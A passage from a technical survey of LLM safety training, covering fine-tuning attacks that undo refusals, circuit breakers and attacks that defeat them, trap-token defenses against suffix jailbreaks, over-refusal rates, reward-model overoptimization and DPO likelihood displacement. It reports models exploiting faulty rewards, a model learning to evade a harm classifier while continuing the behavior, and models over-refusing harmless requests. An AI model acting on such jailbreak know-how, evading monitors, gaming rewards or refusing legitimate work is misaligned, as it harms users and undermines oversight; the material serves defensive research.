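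Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues then used a loss that limits how much training changes the first five tokens of an answer. After a full run on the same examples, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the restriction. The restriction somewhat reduced what Llama-2 learned from harmless data, where accuracy on grade-school mathematics reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%, but it did not reduce what Gemma learned.

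More recent training methods can affect later parts of the response without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt harmful answers wherever they begin. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, one list per token at each layer. Circuit-breaker training compares these representations in the original model with those in the model under training:

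L = c_s × max(0, cos(rep_orig(x_s), rep_new(x_s))) + c_r × ‖rep_orig(x_r) − rep_new(x_r)‖

The examples x_s contain harmful text, and the examples x_r contain text that the model should handle as before. For harmful text, the cosine starts at 1, and training pushes it down to 0, where the new representation is at right angles to the old one. Because of the max, pushing the cosine below 0 doesn't reduce the loss further. The second term penalizes changes to the representations of the other text. During training, c_s falls and c_r rises.

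Across ten test settings, including requests without an attack, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3 8B. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues used none of these attacks to generate training examples, so the result is stronger than R2D2's success against the attack it was trained against. But protection depended largely on how closely the harmful topics in training matched those in the test.

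A right angle between two representations is only a stand-in for a harmless answer. The loss covers two layers of the network and the harmful texts in the training set, so an unusual input may lead to harmful text through representations that training never changed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, got past the defense on every request by attacking the model's input vectors directly. Undefended models failed too, and the attack requires access that users of a hosted model lack. Geisler and colleagues' attack on circuit breakers, by contrast, changed only the text of the prompt.

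As an alternative, Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect harm from the model's representations and stop the response. These classifiers worked nearly as well, but the attackers in the test did not know about them. Using such a classifier in training carries a separate risk, because the model can learn to evade detection while continuing the behavior.

### Refusing harmless requests

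A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The attack success rate therefore can't distinguish a model that recognizes harm from one that avoids anything resembling it. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a side effect of training on refusals, and a defense that causes it can look more robust than it is.

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from real conversations. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3, while R2D2 refused 10.6%. Most everyday requests are clearly harmless, however. Refusal rates are often much higher on benchmarks such as XSTest, which consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

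In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several defenses against attacks spread over multiple messages. The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B, and the last three columns show how often the model refused harmless requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, here a refusal and a harmful answer.

| Defense | Attack success | XSTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
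|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Training on refusals | 19.5% | 27.2% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 20.0% | 17.3% | 41.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 23.6% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

The circuit breakers in this table refused far more often than Zou and colleagues' results suggest. The benchmarks are harder, and Lu and colleagues used different training data. Zou and colleagues had also included XSTest among the examples to preserve, so their released models had already trained on that benchmark. Circuit breakers don't always over-refuse more than refusal training does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports over-refusal of 16.5% for circuit breakers and 39.5% for refusal training on Llama-3 8B.

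Lu and colleagues trace the problem to overlapping representations. A question about how methamphetamine harms the body lies close to requests for help making it, so a loss that moves one tends to move the other. X-Boundary adds a term that pushes the representations of refusals and of borderline harmless answers toward right angles:

L_sep = average of max(0, cos(rep_new(refusal), rep_orig(harmless answer)))

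This removed most of the extra refusals at the same attack success rate (last row of the table). At least some of the over-refusal therefore came from the loss and was avoidable, although the refusal rate on PHTest was still double that of the original model.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can increase its refusals of harmless ones more than it reduces successful attacks. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models on the same mixture of harmless and safety-related requests. On Llama-3.1 8B, training the model to imitate example answers reduced the success rate of one large set of jailbreak prompts only from 55.5% to 47.8%, while refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. On Gemma-2 9B, adding written reasoning about whether each request was safe cut XSTest refusals to 0.8%, compared with 36.0% for plain imitation,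 and also reduced successful attacks. The same change left XSTest refusals at 42.8% on Llama, so its benefit depends heavily on the model.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses that refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions on average, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found more over-refusal on XSTest than on general conversation. It found that the same defense can behave very differently on different models.

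### A defense built around the attacker's loss

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the attacker's surrogate to design a defense. It targets attacks that search for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the request, that makes the fixed opening more likely. Snare trains the model so that this search leads to suffixes containing at least one of 100 rare "trap" tokens. The attack then either fails or can be identified by the trap tokens in the prompt.

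Let L(S) be the attacker's loss, the negative log-likelihood of the fixed opening, for a random suffix S, and let S′ be the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap. Training combines a loss that preserves ordinary answers with four others:

| Loss | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ) | Suffixes with a trap look better to the attacker than those without |
| max(0, g(trap) − g(other) + δ) | The gradient favors trap tokens; g is the most favorable slope in each group, and lower is better for the attacker |
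| max(0, η − L(S′)) | The fixed opening remains unlikely even with a trap |
| max(0, L_N(S′) − L(S′) + τ) | A harmless reply N that isn't a refusal is more likely than the fixed opening |

The first and third losses are both zero only if L(S′) lies between η and L(S) − γ, so a trap must look like progress without being enough for the attack to succeed. Some attacks stop as soon as a response contains no refusal phrase, and the last loss exploits this metric. When the defense was tested against one such attack, AutoDAN, 96–100% of the successes it declared were false.

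In the main result, the average attack success rate falls from 53% to 1% across three models and five attacks. An attack counts as a failure here if its prompt contains enough trap tokens to trace, even if the model gave harmful help. If every harmful answer counts as a success, the rate is 8.3%. Tracing therefore protects users only if the developer blocks the prompts it identifies. Tracing caught 109 of 124 successful attacks, but 91 of those 109 came from a single attack called Transfer. For the other four attacks, it caught 18 of 33.

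Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the traps. Some avoided all 100 trap tokens, some added a penalty for using them, and some searched for eight times as many steps. None of these attacks succeeded, but all were variants of GCG that kept the fixed opening as the target. The tests also used only one model, on which ordinary GCG had succeeded just 28% of the time without a defense.

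Du and colleagues argue that the likelihood of that opening captures a weakness that every such attack exploits, however it finds its suffix. Geisler and colleagues' results count against this, because some of their successful attacks produced responses that began with a refusal and then gave the answer. Snare's losses do not directly make such responses less likely.

There is some evidence that Snare also protects against attacks that don't search for a suffix. Three such attacks had average success rates of 17–41% without Snare and 4–8% with it, although one still succeeded 21% of the time on Qwen-2.5 7B. Snare was less effective against Transfer, an attack designed to drop unnecessary constraints from the attacker's search. Transfer's rate of harmful answers fell only from about 69% to 30%, while the rate for JSAA, an attack that was stronger without the defense, fell from about 85% to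 5%. The two attacks differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective. A direct test would optimize the harmfulness of the defended model's own responses, as Geisler and colleagues did against circuit breakers.

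## Reward models and the point where more optimization makes answers worse

Developers often can't write down what makes an answer good, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. When developers optimize a chatbot's answers for that score, the answers tend to improve at first. With more optimization, they can get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

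### From pairwise choices to a score

Most reward models link scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person shown answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x prefers y₁:

P(y₁ preferred | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If the reward model scores y₁ at 1.5 and y₂ at 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ is 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose y₁ and 1.31 if they chose y₂. If 73% of raters prefer y₁, the average loss is 0.58, the lowest possible. Widening the gap between the scores from 1 to 2 would raise the average loss to 0.66, because the predicted probability would be too high. The gap therefore reflects both which answer raters prefer and how strongly they agree.

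A reward model's predictions about which answer people prefer depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this is a problem when combining several reward models, since each may have a different zero point. They add a small penalty during training that keeps the scores near zero.

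Training a chatbot with a reward model involves two surrogates. The goal is an answer that people would approve of if they understood it fully. Raters' choices are a surrogate for that approval, and the reward model, whose scores developers use to train the chatbot, is a surrogate for the raters. Each step adds errors. Raters may choose an answer that only looks right, as when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. They also disagree with each other. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement at 60–75%. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models with up to 3 billion parameters, which matched the human choice in 66–71% of comparisons on two tasks.

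### An experiment with a gold model in place of people

Tracking how answer quality changes during optimization would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth and called the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

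They compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning (PPO), and measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, this depends only on the number of candidates:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 candidates, it is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fit the average gold reward R:

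- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has an average reward of 0. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. This β is fitted, unlike the KL penalty weight that usually has the same symbol. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats), which takes about 147 candidates and gives a gold reward of 1.0. With 1,000 candidates the gold reward is 0.95, and with 60,000 it is 0.66. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think each increase in candidates had helped. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

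Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula at very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as much data improved results, but training on the same data four times did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

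The KL divergence at which more optimization starts to make answers worse differs between optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A developer who finds a safe KL limit for best-of-n can't assume that the same limit will work for reinforcement learning.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning acted like stopping training early. Training settled closer to the starting model, which could keep the model from passing the peak in gold reward, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

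Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would never make the average gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues instead attribute most of the decline to the reward model's less reliable scores on answers that differ from those in its training data.

The gold reward doesn't always drop before training ends. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a light KL penalty, and the gold reward levelled off. By the end of training, 41–66% of the gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in the gold reward.

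### How much optimization the data can support

The fitted curves don't give a formula for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain.

To test the dependence on M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers from a chatbot for each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the peak in the average gold reward.

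For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M after the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

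The result implies that developers should increase the KL budget in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget gives up some of the improvement the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. In best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates should grow in proportion to the data.

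The theory gives much less guidance on where to start. If M is 300,000 and all the data are relevant to every prompt, the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable stops growing at a KL divergence of about 6.7 nats, half the value at which their upper bound levels off. In best-of-n, these two points correspond to about 2,100 and 1.6 million candidates. A developer would still have to find the peak by testing. The experiments also involved only selecting or reweighting existing answers, not training a chatbot, so the advice is untested for reinforcement learning.

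Wang and colleagues found a larger benefit from more data using a different measure, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match. With 64 candidates, this share fell from 42% at 5,000 comparisons to 25% at 20,000 and 17% at 80,000.

### Why errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most

Optimization concentrates on high-scoring answers, so mistakes about those answers do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this damage. With a KL penalty of weight β, ideal training would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the probability of an answer scoring 1.0 grows by a factor about 148 times as large as that of an answer scoring 0.5.

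Suppose that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy puts some answers in the wrong order but gives out the same range of scores. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true quality after training is

∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)], with u running from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true quality of answers with the proxy score u. The table applies this formula to an accurate proxy and to two faulty ones. One faulty proxy ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, and the other does the same to the better half. Before training, average quality is 0.50.

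| β | KL divergence | Accurate proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

A proxy's errors in ranking the worse half of answers have little effect on quality, and the effect shrinks as optimization increases. Errors in the better half cause overoptimization, in which quality rises to about 0.63 and then falls back toward its starting level. Yet each faulty proxy orders 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, so a benchmark of random pairs would give them the same score. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can come close to the best possible result at a moderate KL divergence.

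Reward models are likely to be weak at judging excellent answers because their training pairs usually come from the starting model, which rarely produces such answers. Excellent answers are easier to get from a stronger model, but a reward model trained on them may learn superficial features of that model's style.

### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining them should make each mistake harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores:

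- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2.0. The variance rule, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, also ranks the second answer higher when λ is 0.5. The second scores 2.5 and the first scores 1.0, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4.

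Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but optimizing its lowest score, or its mean minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented it. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its final gold reward was much lower.

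Eisenstein and colleagues, using preference labels from people, reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles of reward models. On a summarization task, the summary a single reward model chose from several was better than the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members shared the same pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, however, ensembles did not prevent mistakes that all the members shared. In one task's human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists.

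*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically when an ensemble of reward models helps and when it doesn't. As the ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, and training approaches the result that the members' average reward would produce. If the members share a bias, that average has it too, and adding members doesn't remove it.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single reward model with three output layers also reduced overoptimization, while needing less compute than three full models.

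The lowest-score rule worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the alternatives. When Wang and colleagues applied it to two reward models from different model families, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% after training on one reward model. The average answer had grown to 728 tokens.

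### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring lowers the score of an answer when there is reason to distrust it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n can be a poor way to use extra candidates, and proposes a pessimistic method for choosing among them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They adjust the score of each answer separately:

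adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)

The error comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so a large error suggests that the reward model may be unreliable too.

Yu and colleagues tested this on questions with known correct answers, so they did not need a gold model. The table gives accuracy at the best number of candidates, then at 512. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

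| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests. On the last two, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse and the penalty only partly offset this. The method also assumes that unfamiliar answers have the inflated scores, so it offers little protection when a reward model overrates something the chatbot already does often.

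### Fresh labels and random checks

A more direct remedy is to collect new preferences on the trained model's own answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, the final gold reward should be β × d × log k higher than with one round. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

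In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model that supplied the labels. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though some overoptimization remained. Most methods gained little after the third round, which fits the shrinking increments in the formula.

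Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round also helped. When they continued from the previous round's chatbot instead, a chatbot that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

Wang and colleagues checked some answers during training. A checked answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy score was too far above the gold reward. They varied how often they checked but kept the average penalty the same. Checking 2% of answers with a large penalty gave a win rate of 67.2% against the starting model, hardly better than the 66.6% without checks. Checking 20% with a penalty one-tenth as large gave 71.4%. They suggest that rare, large penalties make training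 erratic because a few answers dominate each update.

Checking only the answers scored much higher by one reward model than by another gave 73.1%, with fewer than half as many checks. But a chatbot can adapt to a predictable rule. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, though this could have been due to chance.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces a single learned score with a list of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria of weight 3 and 1 but misses one of weight 2 gets a reward of 4/6. Style adds nothing to the reward unless a criterion mentions it, so developers can learn from a stronger model's answers with less risk of rewarding that model's habits.

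Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write rubrics, then improve them by comparing two strong answers and adding criteria for what distinguished them. In one medical example, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

The first version of the rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones, partly because ties counted as errors. Repeated refinement with varied, high-quality answers raised these figures to 69.8% and 47.9%. A model trained on the refined health rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons against a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the first version. In finance, the rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. Refining the rubrics with a single pair of excellent answers helped more than with a pair of good ones, as the theory about high-scoring answers predicts.

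Refining the rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Win rates peaked early and dropped quickly with the first rubrics, but declined only late in training with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. But scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

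### The gold reward is also a model

In most of these experiments, another model's score stands in for the true quality of an answer. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because their experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. If both models overrate confident answers, for instance, optimization will produce more of them and raise the gold reward too. The gold reward could then peak later than human approval, making overoptimization look milder than it is.

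Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this effect. They first judged their results with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. When they switched to a language model as the judge, one that had not been trained on that data, they saw more cases where further reinforcement learning lowered the win rate.

Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two gold reward models, which had a correlation of 0.925, and checked the result against judges from other model families. Those judges agreed with the gold reward on 85–87% of pairs. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one gold model explains the results, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the gold reward.

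The rise and fall does not depend on a gold model, since Yu and colleagues also found it when they scored answers for correctness. However, developers have the least need for a reward model on tasks where a computer can check the answers. None of these experiments used human raters to find where the peak lies for open-ended answers.

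## Training formulas that move probability to the wrong responses

Reward models cause overoptimization by scoring some answers wrongly. Training can also go wrong when every preference label is right, because the formula that turns labels into weight changes is itself a surrogate. For example, it may reward a wide gap between the probabilities of two responses when the developer wants the better response to become more likely.

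### The margin in the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty, with weight β and a reference model that is normally the starting model. The best policy for that objective is

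π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model of preferences needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. With π for the model in training, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

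L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The reference probabilities stay fixed, so training can lower this loss only by widening the margin, log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x).

Suppose the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses start at −1 and −2, and training moves them to −3 and −8. The margin between them grows from 1 to 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. But the probability of the preferred response drops from 37% to 5%, and about 95% of the probability lies on responses other than these two. Log-probabilities of −0.1 and −5.1 would give the same loss, with the preferred response at 90%.

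Real datasets usually have one or a few pairs per prompt, so the total probability of all other responses can rise. If the data compared every possible response with every other, the margins would determine all the probabilities.

### How training "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

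To find the simplest conditions that produce it, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they applied DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Opposite or different tokens that gained |
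|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

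The reversal in OLMo-1B didn't last. In the eight runs where the loss never rose, "Yes" had gained about 40 percentage points after five steps, but by step 25 "no" with a space in front had gained 90 points. The initial fine-tuning also mattered, since without it "No" fell only from 98% to 85% and none of the opposite tokens gained much.

Razin and colleagues attribute the shift to how a model scores tokens. Each token has a fixed-length list of numbers, its unembedding vector. Training on a pair also favors other tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and each vector is a single number for how negative the token is, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so an update in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2, lowers "No" by 1 and raises "Yes"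 by 1. If the probabilities were 30% for "Never", 60% for "No" and 10% for "Yes", they become 8%, 41% and 51%. "No" is now further ahead of "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two responses to each request in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the responses, and refusals counted as better than other responses. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them.

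After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on new requests. Training only on pairs of refusals also made the models refuse less, so the pairs in which both answers were harmful don't account for the drop.

For longer responses, the theory depends on the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers from which it predicts each next token. Let S⁺ be the sum of these lists over the tokens of the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

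CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

If S⁺ is (3, 1) and S⁻ is (4, 1), the CHES score is 13 − 10 = 3. If S⁻ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts more displacement. In groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, the ranking by CHES score matched the ranking by severity of displacement exactly. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict the severity.

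### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised term

Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 of roughly 370. The second was to keep all the pairs and add a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺ | x), which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. Both prevented the fall in refusal rates, and filtering raised them more. The table shows how the average log-probability of the preferred responses changed.

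| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on refusals paired with harmful answers, from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering did not stop displacement, since the preferred refusals still became much less likely. But the models refused more often, so much of the lost probability must have gone to refusals with other wording. The supervised term stopped displacement but improved refusals less than filtering did. The probability of one particular refusal is therefore a poor measure of whether a model refuses.

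Filtering also discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Since all the training requests were unsafe, some of the gain could be a general tendency to refuse.

In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly before it declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout, so a check early in training could miss the displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response. Some of the lost probability may go to these paraphrases.

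Other researchers have changed the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other measures of distance, and *ACPO* (2026) constrains the two responses differently in models that handle both images and text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists displacement as a critical issue for direct methods. It argues that similar pairs may contain useful information even if they don't suit a loss that rewards only the margin, which is a reason to keep them.

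### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses, each a function of z, which is β times the change in margin from the reference model:

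- **DPO:** −log σ(z)
- **IPO:** (z − 1)²
- **SLiC:** max(0, 1 − z)

GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. With a weak KL constraint, models did best after training on only 25% of the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. This is likely because the IPO loss rises again once z passes 1, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

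Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result isn't evidence for that formula in particular.

Developers would find it hard to detect the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no relationship with how often the model ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. For IPO, larger models did better on both measures, but the two had no clear relationship among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative about the win rate.

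Rafailov and colleagues also found that win rates for summaries rose as the preferred responses' probability began to fall, and declined only after it had fallen further. Part of the fall is expected if the starting model has learned to imitate the preferred responses, because any substantial move away from that model tends to make those responses less likely.

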